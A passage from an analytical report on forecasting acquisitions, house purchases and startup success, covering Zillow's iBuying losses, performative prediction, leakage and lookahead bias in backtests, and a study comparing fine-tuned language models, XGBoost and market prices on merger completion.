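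Opendoor, Zillow's largest rival, reported better results, but they don't show that its forecasts were better. Opendoor (2021) bought 15,181 houses in the third quarter and reported a contribution margin, a measure of profit on the houses it sold, of 7.5%, down from 10.8%. That figure leaves out houses Opendoor had not yet sold, and Zillow's big write-down was on unsold houses.

Others emphasise adverse selection, in which the better-informed side of the market accepts mainly the deals that are bad for the other side. This causes the winner's curse in the house example. *Why is Intermediating Houses so Difficult* (Buchak, Matvos and colleagues, 2020) argues that an iBuyer has to trade speed against accuracy. Owners value a quick offer, but it leaves the iBuyer little time to discover what is wrong with the house. Buchak and colleagues found that a simple formula based on a house's recorded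 characteristics explained iBuyers' prices well. Those characteristics may not include a damp cellar or a noisy neighbour that the owner knows about.

The researchers also found that iBuyers concentrate on easy-to-value houses in markets where houses sell quickly, which limits the problem. They built a model of a housing market with adverse selection and fitted it to the data. In an article for Columbia Business School, co-author Tomasz Piskorski reports that a valuation error of just above 5% can be enough to attract owners of houses with problems and make the iBuyers' market share collapse.

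Only about 10% of owners accepted Zillow's offers, so this kind of selection could have been strong. If the company in the earlier example lowered its offers until only 10% of owners accepted, it would have overvalued the houses it bought by 8.8% on average. Its offers would be 6.4% below its valuations, so it would still overpay by 2.4%. The effect on Zillow was probably smaller, because many owners must have refused for reasons unrelated to valuation errors.

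Piskorski thinks his work anticipated Zillow's exit, and Stanford GSB reports that another co-author, Amit Seru, was not surprised by it. They deserve credit for warning about the business before it failed. However, their data cover 2013 to 2018, and being right that the business would be difficult doesn't show that adverse selection caused the losses of 2021. An explanation based on adverse selection would also have to account for why the result became so much worse within six months.

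The two explanations may be partly the same. Suppose a market cools and the model's valuations lag behind, so they are all 5% too high. In the example, the share of owners who accept rises from 50% to 84%, and the average overpayment rises from 4.0% to 6.4%. If prices rise and the valuations are 5% too low instead, only 16% accept. A company with an out-of-date model therefore buys most when its valuations are most inflated, even if nobody in the company decides to expand.

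But Zillow did decide to expand. A company that deliberately adds 5% to accurate valuations has the same 84% of its offers accepted and overpays by the same amount, so the jump in purchases in the third quarter is equally consistent with deliberate growth and outdated valuations. The growth also made any mistake more expensive, because Zillow owned far more houses when it discovered the problem.

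The shortage of renovation capacity explains the October pause and some of the missing revenue. It also made Zillow hold houses for longer. If monthly changes in house prices are independent, the typical forecast error grows with the square root of time, so it is 41% larger after six months than after three. Delays are less convincing as the main cause of the write-down, because they don't explain why the original offers were so high.

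Records for individual houses could help distinguish these explanations. Many owners who refused Zillow's offer later sold to someone else, so their sale prices would be available for comparison.

| Explanation | Pattern to look for in the records |
|---|---|
| Forecast error | Valuations were too high even for houses whose owners refused |
| Adverse selection | Valuations were right for all houses on average, but too high for those Zillow bought |
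| Pace of purchases | Zillow raised its offers relative to its valuations |
| Renovation capacity | Losses were largest on houses that waited longest |

Zillow's financial reports give totals, not valuations and offers for each house, and they don't separate what the model predicted from what managers chose to pay. The case therefore can't prove which explanation mattered most or show that algorithms are worse than people at pricing houses. It does show that a company can test a forecasting plan extensively on past data and still be surprised by the size of its errors.

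### Venture firms that adopt data tools

A house buyer's model affects which houses the company ends up with. In venture investing, data tools may also affect which kinds of company get money at all. In *Data-driven Investors*, Bonelli (2023) studied venture firms that adopt technologies such as machine learning. In the latest version, from February 2025, Bonelli finds that these firms become better at screening startups that resemble those in historical data, and shift their investments towards them. They also become less likely to fund innovative startups that go on to achieve a rare major success. In an earlier version, Bonelli described the better screening as avoiding more failures among startups with familiar kinds of business.

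Firms that adopt data tools may differ from other firms in many ways, and some may have planned to make safer investments anyway. Bonelli therefore uses differences in automated screening that plausibly arose for reasons unrelated to the firms' plans. The results are in the same direction, which makes it more likely that the tools caused the change.

Shifting toward familiar startups can make sense for the investor. Suppose 30% of familiar startups return four times the money and 1.5% of unfamiliar ones return a hundred times the money, while the rest return nothing. The average return is then 1.2 times the investment for familiar startups and 1.5 times for unfamiliar ones. A data tool helps a firm pick better familiar startups, so that 40% of its picks succeed and their average return rises to 1.6. The tool doesn't help with unfamiliar startups because there are too few examples to learn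 from. If the firm used to split 100 investments equally between the two groups and now puts 90 into familiar startups, its average return rises from 1.35 to 1.59, but its expected number of hundredfold successes falls from 0.75 to 0.15.

An unusual startup may get a low score from such a tool only because the records contain few similar companies. Its founder probably has a better chance with investors who don't rely on the tool. Bonelli's findings are about the choices of firms that adopted the tools. They don't by themselves show that unusual startups got less money overall, because other investors could have funded them.

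Data tools may also help some founders whom investors used to overlook. ECGI's *Breaking Network Barriers in the Era of Data-Driven Venture Capitalists* describes how firms that once relied on referrals now use hiring activity, website traffic and founders' backgrounds to track thousands of startups. This could help a founder who has a familiar kind of business but no contacts among investors, though it would do less for a well-connected founder whose idea is unlike any in the records.

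### Models that shape their own training data

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, developed a general theory of models that change what they predict. They call a prediction performative when it influences the outcome it aims to predict. Write $\theta$ for a model and $D(\theta)$ for the distribution of cases that results when people act on it. If $Z$ is a case with its features and outcome, and $\ell$ is the loss, the model's performative risk is

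$$R(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim D(\theta)}\, \ell(Z; \theta)$$

In the ordinary theory, the distribution of cases doesn't depend on the model, but here a new model changes both the predictions and the cases being predicted. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) calls a model performatively optimal if it has the lowest possible performative risk.

Most firms don't search for that model. They retrain on the latest data, use the new model, collect more data and retrain again. If the process settles down, it does so at a performatively stable model $\theta_S$, which has the lowest loss on the data that its own use produces:

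$$\theta_S \in \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim D(\theta_S)}\, \ell(Z; \theta)$$

The process may also never settle. Suppose the company in the house example retrains only on its latest purchases, because those are the houses whose resale value it observes. If it overvalued them by 4.0%, the new model lowers every valuation by that much. Owners then accept only offers where the original error was even larger, so the company overpays again.

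| Round | Total cut in valuations | Owners who accept | Average overpayment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 50% | 4.0% |
| 2 | 4.0% | 21% | 2.8% |
| 3 | 6.8% | 9% | 2.3% |
| 4 | 9.1% | 3% | 2.0% |

The company buys fewer and fewer houses and never stops overpaying. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes a version of retraining that keeps each new model close to the previous one, but here that would only slow the decline.

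If every owner would give up 5% of the value for a quick sale, retraining does settle on a stable model. Its valuations are 2.6% lower than at the start, and 68% of owners accept. On average, the company pays exactly what the houses it buys are worth, so it makes no profit before costs. The model is stable because its average error on those houses is zero, but its valuations are 2.6% too low for houses in general.

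Retraining on all recorded sales in the area would avoid this downward bias, but those sales include the company's own purchases. If these make up a fifth of the sales, the model is trained on their inflated prices as if they were fair, and owners insist on full value, retraining settles on valuations about 0.9% too high. This was probably a small problem for Zillow, since all iBuyers together had only 1.9% of the market in the third quarter of 2021. It could matter more in a city where iBuyers bought a large share of the houses.

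Some predictions also make themselves come true. Suppose that startups of a new kind succeed 10% of the time with funding and 2% of the time without it, and that all their potential investors use the same model and fund any startup with a predicted chance of success above 5%. If the model predicts 2%, nobody invests and 2% succeed. If it predicts 10%, they get funding and 10% succeed. The new data would confirm either prediction, so both are stable. This differs from the selective labels problem, in which the rejected founders' outcomes with funding stay unknown but the model doesn't affect how likely they are to succeed.

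The pessimistic model even has the better Brier score, 0.020 compared with 0.090, because near-certain failure is easier to predict than an outcome with a 10% chance of success. So the model with the lowest performative risk leaves these startups without money. A stable model can also predict badly. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which methods that look for a stable model find the one with the highest performative risk.

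People may also change their features to get a better prediction, which the theory of Perdomo and colleagues covers as a special case. In the earlier example, hiring a leading adviser raises a deal's forecast but not its chance of closing. If every company hired one, the closing rate for leading advisers' deals would fall to 81%, the average for all deals, but a model trained on the old records would still predict 88%.

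## How to test a model on deals it has not seen

Zillow tested its plan on historical data and in simulations, but its losses still came as a surprise. How much a modeller can learn from a test on old deals depends on which deals they hold back from training.

| Test | Deals held back | What the score estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Random split | A random fifth of all deals | Accuracy on more deals from the same mix |
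| Out-of-time test | Every deal after a certain date | Accuracy on the deals that came next |
| Held-out group | Every deal from one country or sector | Accuracy on a kind of deal with no records |

A random split lets a model learn from deals made after the one it predicts. Suppose companies announce 100 mergers between competitors every year. For nine years 90% of them close, but a stricter regulator takes over at the start of year ten and only half of that year's deals close. A random 80/20 split puts about 80 of the year-ten deals into the training set. A model with the year as a feature learns the new closing rate from those 80, forecasts 50% for the other 20 and gets a Brier score of 0.25. Nobody could have made that forecast from those outcomes at the start of year ten, because the outcomes didn't exist yet. In an out-of-time test, the model would train only on the first nine years,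 forecast 90% for year ten and score 0.41.

Removing the year from the features might not hide a deal's date from the model. Quariguasi Frota Neto, Bozos and colleagues (2025), in *Are acquirer stock price reactions to M&A announcements in any way predictable?*, use the US central bank's interest rate as a feature. Deals from the same month share the same rate, so under a random split a flexible model could use it to infer roughly when a deal happened. The researchers train only on deals from before each test year, so the model can't use later events to predict earlier ones.

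Sorting deals by announcement date is not enough, because their outcomes may not be known until later. A merger announced in November 2018 may close in June 2019, so a model trained on 31 December 2018 should not have that outcome in its training data. The delay is much longer for startups. If a label takes eight years, as it does for failures in VCBench, the labels for companies founded in 2010 are complete only in 2018, and nobody can fully score forecasts about companies founded in 2018 until 2026.

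Holding out a group suits an investor who is about to enter a new market. With records from ten countries, a modeller can train on nine, test on the tenth and repeat this for each country. That gives only ten results, even if the records cover thousands of deals, so the average is a rough guide to how the model would perform in an eleventh country. The countries also share events, so a model tested on German deals from 2020 may have trained on French deals affected by the same pandemic, unless the modeller also holds out the later years for every country.

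### Information from after the forecast date

None of these tests is reliable if the records contain information from the future, which is a form of leakage. *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (2022) collects 20 papers from 17 fields that point out errors in machine-learning research. The errors affect 329 studies, and leakage appears in all 17 fields. The papers are not a systematic sample, so these figures don't show how common the problem is in research overall.

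Later edits to records are one way that a test can include information from after a deal. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) note in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that the energy company Enron drastically changed its reported earnings for 1998 to 2001 in 2002, and that many databases no longer show the original figures. A model tested on bids from 2000 would then use profits that no bidder could have seen. Holding out later deals doesn't reveal this problem, because the test records have gone through the same kind of editing as the training records.

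Some fields reveal the outcome. A completion date, for instance, is blank for every deal that failed. A model that uses the blank as a feature would look almost perfect in any test but be useless on announcement day, when the field is blank for every deal.

Preparing the data can also cause leakage. If a modeller adds copies of failed deals to balance the records and then splits them at random, copies of the same deal can end up in both the training and test sets. The modeller has to split the records before adding copies. Quariguasi Frota Neto and colleagues follow the same principle when they rescale their features, using averages and standard deviations from the training years only.

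### Trying many models on one test set

Even a clean test set can exaggerate a model's accuracy if the modeller uses it repeatedly to choose among models. Suppose 20 models, each with a true accuracy of 84%, are scored on the same 200 deals. Each measured accuracy has a standard error of 2.6 percentage points. If the errors are independent, the highest score will average about 89%, five points above the true accuracy. Models trained on the same records make similar mistakes, which reduces the exaggeration but rarely removes it. Modellers usually address this by choosing a model on one set of held-out deals and scoring it once on another.

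Outcomes that depend on the same event make the problem worse. Paleka and colleagues give the example of forecasting American politics in 2025 from September 2024. A forecaster who treats the coming presidential election as already decided will do very well or very badly on dozens of questions, while a careful forecaster who averages over both possible results will score in the middle. The top scorer among many is therefore likely to be someone who made a lucky bet. The same would be true of a test on a year of mergers that all await the same regulator. Testing over several separate periods helps, provided each begins with a new forecast date.

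Small test sets add to the uncertainty. Karatas and Hirsa list the results of earlier studies of deal completion, including one from 2020 with 411 completed deals and 56 failures. Its best neural network caught 96% of the failures in the training data and 75% of those in the test data. The share fell from 77% to 38% for a plain neural network, and from 58% to 25% for a simpler statistical model. All of the study's test figures for failures are multiples of one eighth, allowing for rounding, which would fit a test set with eight failed deals. If so, the best network caught only three more failures than the plain one.

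### Language models that have read the ending

With a language model, the outcome can leak even if every field in the deal data is clean. A recent model asked whether Shire will succeed in buying ViroPharma has probably been trained on reports that the deal closed in 2014. A backtest, which scores forecasts of past events, can't show from the answer alone whether the model recalled the outcome or predicted it.

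Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, found a way to measure recall separately. They gave Llama-3.3-70B, a model whose training data end in December 2023, nothing but a company's name, its stock-market symbol and a date. They asked whether the share price went up or down that day and allowed the answer "unknown". Their measure is the total probability that the model gives to the two directions:

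$$L = P_{\text{up}} + P_{\text{down}}$$

On 28 July 2020 the photography company Kodak announced a government loan of $765 million to make drug ingredients, and its shares rose by as much as 318% the next day. The model assigned a probability of 99.99% to "up" when given only the company's name and the date 29 July 2020. Across all companies, the yearly average of $L$ was well above zero up to 2023 and almost exactly zero in 2024.

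The researchers then checked whether recall improves forecasts made from news headlines. They regressed the next day's return $Y$ on the model's reading of the headline, $\hat{\mu}$, and on $L$:

$$Y = a + b\,\hat{\mu} + c\,L + d\,(\hat{\mu} \times L)$$

A positive $d$ means that the headline forecasts work better where recall is stronger. Raising $L$ by one standard deviation increased the effect of the headline signal by 0.067 percentage points, about a third of its usual effect of 0.21 points. This alone doesn't prove much, because events that get more coverage may also move prices more. The link disappeared in 2024, as it should if recall explains it, but $L$ was then so close to zero everywhere that it varied too little to give a good estimate of $d$. The most convincing result is that the difference between $P_{\text{up}}$ and $P_{\text{down}}$ predicted returns by itself, with a t-statistic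 of 3.53, although the model had received no news.

How much this inflates a backtest varies. *DatedGPT* (2026) compares versions of the same models trained with and without later text. The later text raised a trading strategy's average return by between 10% and 64% for three models, but did not raise it for a fourth, which performed poorly either way. In *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It*, Li, Wang and Ma (2026) developed a method that weakens the influence of memorised outcomes while a model is answering. They tested it on five very large companies, and the biggest average correction to a model's backtested return was −67.1%. Returns from 2025, after the training data ended, hardly changed for the three larger models. Models should recall famous companies best, so the inflation is probably smaller for a small private deal.

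One solution is to test a model only on events after its training data end, but Paleka and colleagues warn that the data may extend past the official cutoff date. One version of GPT-4o had a stated cutoff of October 2023 and responded that it had no information about later events. When they told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it correctly dated a meeting between the American and Chinese presidents to 15 November. They concede that this could have been a guess, since the press had discussed such a visit in October. A model's release date is a safer limit, unless its operator later adds recent news to its standing instructions.

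A search tool can also leak later information to the model. A date filter can miss it because people update web pages without changing the publication date. Paleka and colleagues found a page dated January 2024 that mentioned a Nobel prize announced that October. Search rankings can also reveal later events, even when the pages are correctly dated. When the researchers searched for the city of Wuhan with results limited to before December 2018, its Institute of Virology featured prominently, probably because today's ranking reflects what happened later. Similarly, a search about an old merger might rank an obscure regulator first because it eventually blocked the deal.

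The choice of questions can reveal answers too. In 2021, someone could reasonably have asked whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. If that question appears in a 2025 test because its answer is already known, the answer must be no, since she would not have turned 100 until 2026. A similar problem arises if a researcher in 2026 collects questions about whether mergers will close by the end of 2027 and keeps only the settled ones. The set will contain too many closings, because it includes the deals that have already closed but leaves out those still pending. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one existing set and at least 10% in another revealed their answers in this way.

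### Three ways to keep hindsight out of startup tests

VCBench hides who the founders are. Chen and colleagues tested how well this works by asking language models to identify 300 successful founders. Gemini-2.5-Pro, with web search, identified 77.0% from the records before anonymisation and 15.1% from the final anonymised format. DeepSeek-R1, without web search, identified 17.2% before anonymisation and 1.3% after. Most of the drop came from removing the names of people and institutions.

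Even 15.1% is about one founder in seven, so a test that allows web search would still be unsafe. The offline figure of 1.3% is much better, but if a model recognised that share of the 810 successful founders, that would be about 11 people. This could explain a good part of DeepSeek-V3's high precision, which is based on only 24 correct picks, but it would matter less for GPT-4o, which made about 131. Chen and colleagues examined one group of founders on which precision was unusually high. They found no explicit identifications in the models' outputs and attributed the result to founders with very successful earlier companies. Anonymisation also removes the dates needed to run an out-of-time test on the profiles.

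Bae, Malberg and colleagues (2026), in *DIALECTIC*, keep the company names and restrict the information by date. Their system uses GPT-5-mini to collect facts about a startup, write arguments for and against investing, criticise them and compare the best on each side. They tested it on European startups that five venture funds had considered in 2021, counting a startup as successful if it raised a later funding round by September 2025. They took company data from a January 2022 copy of Crunchbase, used archived versions of the startups' websites and limited web searches by date. Of 3,441 companies, 259 met these requirements.

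Bae and colleagues admit that some hindsight may remain. Some startups had announced their first funding before the Crunchbase copy was made, so a few fields may contain information from after the funding. They also say that GPT-5-mini may have seen data about these companies in training, which could inflate the results of the simple prompt they used for comparison. But their own system runs on the same model, so its results could be inflated too. Its searches also depend on the kind of date filter that Paleka and colleagues found unreliable.

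Even with hindsight, the system did not score well. The researchers tuned it on 129 of the startups and tested it on the other 130, and it did worse on the second group. Its average precision there, over all possible cut-offs, was 0.242. A random ranking would score about 0.25, because 25% of the startups succeeded. The funds had invested in only three of the 130 test companies, far too few to support Bae and colleagues' conclusion that the system matches the precision of human investors.

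The cleanest way to avoid hindsight is to forecast outcomes that have not happened yet. *YC Bench* (Benhenda, 2026) proposes doing this with Y Combinator, which funds around 200 startups at a time and presents them to investors three months later. Forecasters would name the most promising tenth as soon as Y Combinator publishes the list of startups. The outcomes cannot be in any model's training data, and the wait for them is months instead of years.

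This faster test relies on a weaker label. Only 11 of the 196 startups in the first batch, in early 2026, had disclosed figures such as revenue or users. Benhenda ranked the others by how often Google results mentioned their web addresses. So far he has scored only a simple baseline forecast, which uses the number of such mentions before the application deadline. It got 14 of the top 20 right, but it largely uses mentions in one period to predict mentions in the next. Of the 11 startups with disclosed figures, it found six. Benhenda also counted the earlier mentions by searching a past date range, so this first result is a backtest.

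### Predicting how a buyer's shares will react

The study by Quariguasi Frota Neto and colleagues is a good example of an out-of-time test on real acquisitions. They asked whether anyone could predict how a buyer's share price would react to a deal's announcement. Their data cover 9,517 announcements by listed American companies from 1992 to 2022, excluding banks, utilities and deals below $10 million. The label is the buyer's return over three trading days around the announcement, minus the return expected from the market's movement. This adjusted return averaged 1.10%, with a standard deviation of 7.65%, and was negative for 44% of the deals.

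The models used 33 features describing the buyer, the target, the deal and the economy. The researchers trained them on deals from 1992 to 1996 and forecast 1997. They then moved the five-year training window forward a year at a time until they had forecast 2022. They chose each model's settings using only data from the training years.

They measured success by the out-of-sample $R^2$. With $y_i$ for the actual return, $\hat{y}_i$ for the forecast and $\bar{y}$ for the average return in the training years, it is

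$$R^2_{OS} = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}$$

A perfect model scores 100%, and forecasting the training average for every deal scores zero. A model that predicts less accurately than the training average gets a negative score.

| Model | How it forecasts | Out-of-sample $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | Gradient-boosted trees | 2.13% |
| Random forest | Average of many separate trees | 1.23% |
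| Nearest neighbours | Average of the most similar past deals | 1.11% |
| Lasso | Weighted sum that can drop features | −0.32% |
| Ridge | Weighted sum that discourages large weights | −12.77% |
| Linear regression | Plain weighted sum | −20.96% |

No model exceeded 2.5%. The last three are parametric (they assume a fixed form for the relationship), and none of them beat the average. Results were similar for cash deals, other deals and private targets. Adding a feature for whether the buyer later completed the deal, which nobody knows on announcement day, made no material difference.

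LightGBM's score corresponds to only a slight reduction in the typical error, from about 7.65 to 7.57 percentage points. If its forecasts are calibrated and returns are roughly normal, a deal with a forecast one standard deviation above average still has a 38% chance of a negative reaction, compared with 44% for an average deal. The researchers argue that even a gain this small can matter when billions of dollars are at stake. This is plausible for a company screening many possible deals, but less so for one judging a single deal.

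The test slightly favored the models. The researchers chose features from studies published up to mid-2024, so a forecaster in 1997 could not have had the same list. One feature also marks deals from 2019 to 2021 as pandemic deals, although nobody knew of a pandemic for most of 2019. That feature contributed practically nothing to LightGBM's forecasts.

### Telling noise from shift

A low score can mean that the features don't predict the outcome well, or that the patterns changed after training. Comparing a random split with an out-of-time test helps show which. If a model scores 2% on both, these features predict little of the outcome. If it scores 30% on the random split and 2% on later deals, either the patterns have changed or the random split leaked information about the test deals into the training data.

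Quariguasi Frota Neto and colleagues argue for keeping deals in time order but don't report how their models would have scored on a random split. The nearest substitute is their linear regression fitted to all 9,517 deals at once, which explained only 4.1% of the variation in returns, even on the deals used to fit it. So noise is probably the main reason even the best models achieved so little, though more private information might predict some of what looks like noise here.

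Noise can't explain a score of −20.96%, though. When an outcome is mostly noise, a sensible model predicts close to the average and scores close to zero. Ordinary overfitting can't explain it either. With 33 features and an average of about 1,500 deals in each window, overfitting should lower a linear regression's score by only about two points if the new deals resemble the old ones. The plain regression did worst in 2007, at −234%, and in 2020, at −309%. In 2020 the pandemic pushed market volatility and economic growth far outside their range in the previous five years, and a linear model extends its fitted line to values beyond that range. The 2020 result therefore looks like an effect of covariate shift. The cause of the 2007 result is less clear, and a few deals with extreme feature values could also have produced it.

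Nearest neighbours was the best model in 2020, with a score of only 0.94%. It had also been the best in 2008 and 2009. The researchers tentatively suggest that it adapts quickly when conditions change. It may instead have come first because it can only average past returns, so its forecasts never stray far from them.

### What a passed out-of-time test supports

One good year is weak evidence that a model can predict new deals. A test on 2005 alone would have shown a random forest scoring 11.84%, but in 2006 and 2019 none of the six models beat the average. In each of the other 24 years the best score was positive, which Quariguasi Frota Neto and colleagues take as a sign of some forecasting ability. However, choosing the best of six models after each year has ended is another case of repeated trials. The best model in one year was also the best in the next year 7 times out of 25, and putting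 the same winners in random order would give about six repeats on average.

Passing tests on many different years, without leakage, shows that the modeller's procedure, including how often they retrain the model, coped with the changes in those years. An investor can then reasonably expect a similar score next year, but only if the new deals are of the same kind, the forecast looks equally far ahead, and the deals differ from the training data by about as much as before. A model tested one year ahead may be far less accurate five years ahead.

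The test doesn't cover changes that happen after the test period. A model that predicts whether deals will be completed could have passed every year from 2011 to 2022 without being tested on deals under the 2023 merger thresholds. The test also doesn't show what will happen once a buyer acts on the forecasts, because the sellers in the old records were responding to other buyers' offers.

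## Whether language models escape the limits of deal data

Language models might escape the limits of deal data because developers train them on a vast range of text, and they can apply what they learned from it to the documents of a new deal. Suppose the founder can block a sale and has told a newspaper she will never agree to one. A model that uses only a deal table still gives the bid an 89% chance, because no column records what founders say. A language model can read the interview and lower its forecast, even if no past deal involved a founder like her.

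The case against is that reading a fact doesn't show how much it matters. In the example from Jajal and colleagues near the start of the report, a major shareholder's opposition lowered the model's forecast from 82% to 54%, which cut the odds of a good outcome from about 4.6 to 1 to about 1.2 to 1. That adjustment is right if such opposition is roughly four times as common in deals that fail as in deals that succeed. The model can only have learned such a ratio from past cases, either in its general training text or in the deals used for fine-tuning. If shareholders start to threaten opposition more often as a bargaining tactic, the ratio will fall and the model will lower its forecast too much, just as a logistic regression with an out-of-date weight would.

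### Reading a merger before forecasting it

The merger study by Jajal and colleagues is a good test of both arguments. They trained their system on 1,244 deals announced between January 2022 and January 2025 and tested it on 404 deals across 42 countries, announced between February and December 2025.

Twelve programs, each built on GPT-4.1 or GPT-5, first search a store of dated documents. One looks for unusual clauses in the merger agreement, another lists the large shareholders, and others examine the financing, the regulators and similar past deals. Their notes total about 8,300 tokens (words or parts of words) for a typical forecast. The fine-tuned GPT-4o makes five forecasts from these notes, and the system uses the median.

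The training examples deliberately use hindsight. After each training deal had ended, a program wrote a post-mortem on which early signs had been informative. Another model then wrote the report that a good analyst might have written at an earlier date. The report could use only facts known by that date, but the model used the post-mortem to choose the ones that mattered. GPT-4o learned from these reports. The researchers wrote none for the test deals, so this step could not leak the test outcomes.

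### What the share price implies

Traders make their own forecast whenever they buy or sell the target's shares. Let $S_t$ be the share price on day $t$, $S_t^+$ the value of a share if things go well, and $S_t^-$ its value if the deal collapses. If $p_t$ is the probability that things go well, the price should be roughly

$$S_t = p_t\,S_t^+ + (1-p_t)\,S_t^-$$

Solving for $p_t$ gives the market-implied probability:

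$$p_t = \frac{S_t - S_t^-}{S_t^+ - S_t^-}$$

For ViroPharma, the price was $49.42, the offer was $50 and the old price was $39.38, so this is (49.42 − 39.38)/(50 − 39.38) = 10.04/10.62, or the 94.5% given at the start of the report.

Nobody observes the collapse value, so the result depends on an assumption about it. If traders had expected ViroPharma to fall only to 44 dollars, perhaps because another buyer might appear, the same share price would have implied a 90% chance that the deal would close. A collapse value of 30 dollars would have implied a 97% chance. Jajal and colleagues estimate the collapse value from the average price over the 20 days before the announcement, adjusted for later movements in the stock market. They also discount the cash offer for the time until closing.

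The study's main comparison counts a deal as "going well" if it closes or a higher bid displaces it, since shareholders gain either way. Jajal and colleagues also test a calibrated version of the market's forecast. They fit an S-shaped curve to earlier deals and use it to correct each market-implied probability without changing how the deals rank.

### How the forecasts compared

The first column in the table below gives the class-balanced Brier score, in which collapsed deals carry half the total weight. This score is roughly the sum of the next two columns. Calibration error measures how far the predicted probabilities are from the observed frequencies. The remaining error is what would be left after perfect recalibration, and it is lower for models that better separate risky deals from safe ones. I added the last row for comparison.

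| Forecast | Class-balanced Brier score | Calibration error | Remaining error | Surprise-weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned GPT-4o | 0.151 | 0.039 | 0.112 | 0.187 |
| XGBoost | 0.186 | 0.035 | 0.153 | 0.280 |
| Market price, calibrated | 0.199 | 0.016 | 0.183 | 0.301 |
| Ordinary GPT-4o | 0.201 | 0.089 | 0.111 | 0.226 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.214 | 0.110 | 0.103 | 0.244 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.231 | 0.118 | 0.110 | 0.276 |
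| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.250 | 0.144 | 0.101 | 0.289 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.259 | 0.146 | 0.108 | 0.276 |
| 50% for every deal | 0.250 | 0 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

The fine-tuned model had the best overall score. The five general models received the same notes, and all of them separated risky deals from safe ones better than XGBoost did. But XGBoost beat all five on the overall score because their probabilities were much worse calibrated. Gemini 3 Flash did no better than forecasting 50% for every deal, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did slightly worse.

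Part of this calibration error may come from the scoring. On the invented deals at the start of the report, forecasts that match the true closing rates score about 0.08 worse on the class-balanced measure than forecasts adjusted as if half of all deals failed. That difference counts as calibration error, although the unadjusted forecasts are perfectly calibrated in the ordinary sense. Jajal and colleagues told the language models to start from historical completion rates, so the general models may have lost points for assuming, correctly, that most deals close. XGBoost and the fine-tuned model had an advantage because their training gave failed deals extra weight. The plain Brier score would help show how large this effect is, but the results tables don't include it.

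The extra weight can't explain the whole improvement, though. GPT-4o fine-tuned without added copies of failed deals scored 0.170, which still beats XGBoost. The researchers also tried correcting the probabilities that GPT-4o produced without fine-tuning. The best of three correction methods improved its score from 0.201 to 0.186, and the other two made it worse.

The last column gives more weight to deals that surprised the market, such as one that collapsed after trading as if it were almost certain to close. XGBoost's forecasts had a correlation of 0.75 with market prices, and they were usually wrong when the market was. Its surprise-weighted score of 0.280 is worse than that of a flat 50% forecast. This measure penalises any forecaster who agrees with the market, so a model can do fairly well just by ignoring prices. But the fine-tuned model, whose forecasts had a correlation of only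 0.36 with market prices, did much better than the flat forecast, and that requires real information about the deals.

### What reading added and what past deals added

Jajal and colleagues also retrained the system with parts removed, a procedure called ablation.

| Version of the fine-tuned system | Class-balanced Brier score | Calibration error | Remaining error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0.151 | 0.039 | 0.112 |
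| Only the basic facts of each deal | 0.172 | 0.036 | 0.137 |
| Half of the training deals | 0.177 | 0.062 | 0.115 |
| Training targets ignore the market price | 0.181 | 0.081 | 0.100 |
| Training reports written without hindsight | 0.183 | 0.062 | 0.121 |

Removing most of the notes hardly affected calibration but made the model worse at separating risky deals from safe ones. Halving the number of training deals hurt calibration and almost nothing else. Fine-tuning also mainly improved calibration, cutting GPT-4o's calibration error from 0.089 to 0.039 and leaving the rest of its error almost unchanged.

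So both arguments are partly right. Reading the documents helped the model tell which deals were risky. It needed records of past deals to turn that judgment into a usable probability, and 1,244 were probably still too few. The split between the two kinds of error is rough, because it comes from sorting forecasts into ten groups. Fine-tuning may have improved the ranking of deals in ways the grouping doesn't capture.

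Leaving market prices out of the training targets also made the score worse. The fine-tuned model therefore learned partly from traders, even though its forecasts don't follow theirs closely.

Removing one research program at a time made much less difference. The score stayed between 0.154 and 0.165, and few of the changes were statistically significant. The notes overlap, so a fact missing from one program's notes often appears in another's.

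### The worst forecasts

The researchers took the 100 forecasts with the largest errors and had GPT-5 sort them by cause.

| Main cause | Forecasts |
|---|---|
| The notes lacked an important fact or gave an outdated one | 60 |
| The fact was in the notes, but the model gave it too little weight | 20 |
| The model identified the right risks but gave the wrong probability | 17 |
| A shock that nobody could reasonably have foreseen | 3 |
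| The model made up a fact | 0 |

The system gave one deal a 95% chance of success without information about a clause that would cancel the merger automatically if payments to dissenting shareholders exceeded a limit. It gave another deal 81% although a hostile shareholder owned more than 30% of the company. Other estimates were too low. The system gave one successful deal a 20% chance because its notes described an earlier bid, which had lapsed in 2019, instead of the new offer.

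These examples suggest that a language model has the same trouble with missing facts as any other model. It can use a fact that no table records, but only if somebody gives it a document that contains the fact. Better searching could reduce this problem. The researchers turned off web search only because it could have revealed the outcomes of test deals. An analyst could turn it on for a live deal, but the published scores don't cover the system with web search.

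The figure of 60 is probably too high, because GPT-5 looked for causes after the outcomes were known. After a deal collapses, it is easy to find a fact that seems decisive, but the same fact may have been present in many deals that closed. Some of the 100 forecasts may also concern the same deal, since the system forecast most deals more than once.

A separate check of the written reports found a similar gap. GPT-5 listed the less obvious risks and reassurances that an analyst could have found soon after each announcement. The fine-tuned model's reports covered only 50% of these items, though that was more than twice the 22% covered by the ordinary GPT-4o's reports.

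### How far the merger results extend

The test covers less than a year. About 58 of the 404 deals collapsed without a higher bid, and they count for half of the main score. The share of deals that closed was almost the same in training and testing, at about 84%. The system has therefore not been tested in a year when many more deals failed, which is when its calibration would be most at risk.

The test may also contain too many quick deals. The median US deal takes 175 days to close, so many deals announced late in 2025 would still have been pending at year's end. If the researchers left out deals without an outcome, the last months of the test include few deals that faced long regulatory reviews.

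All the deals were large, mostly worth at least a billion dollars, and all the targets had listed shares. Such deals produce merger agreements, shareholder filings and expert commentary. The sale of a small private company produces few of these documents, and there is no share price to learn from. The result therefore provides little evidence about most acquisitions.

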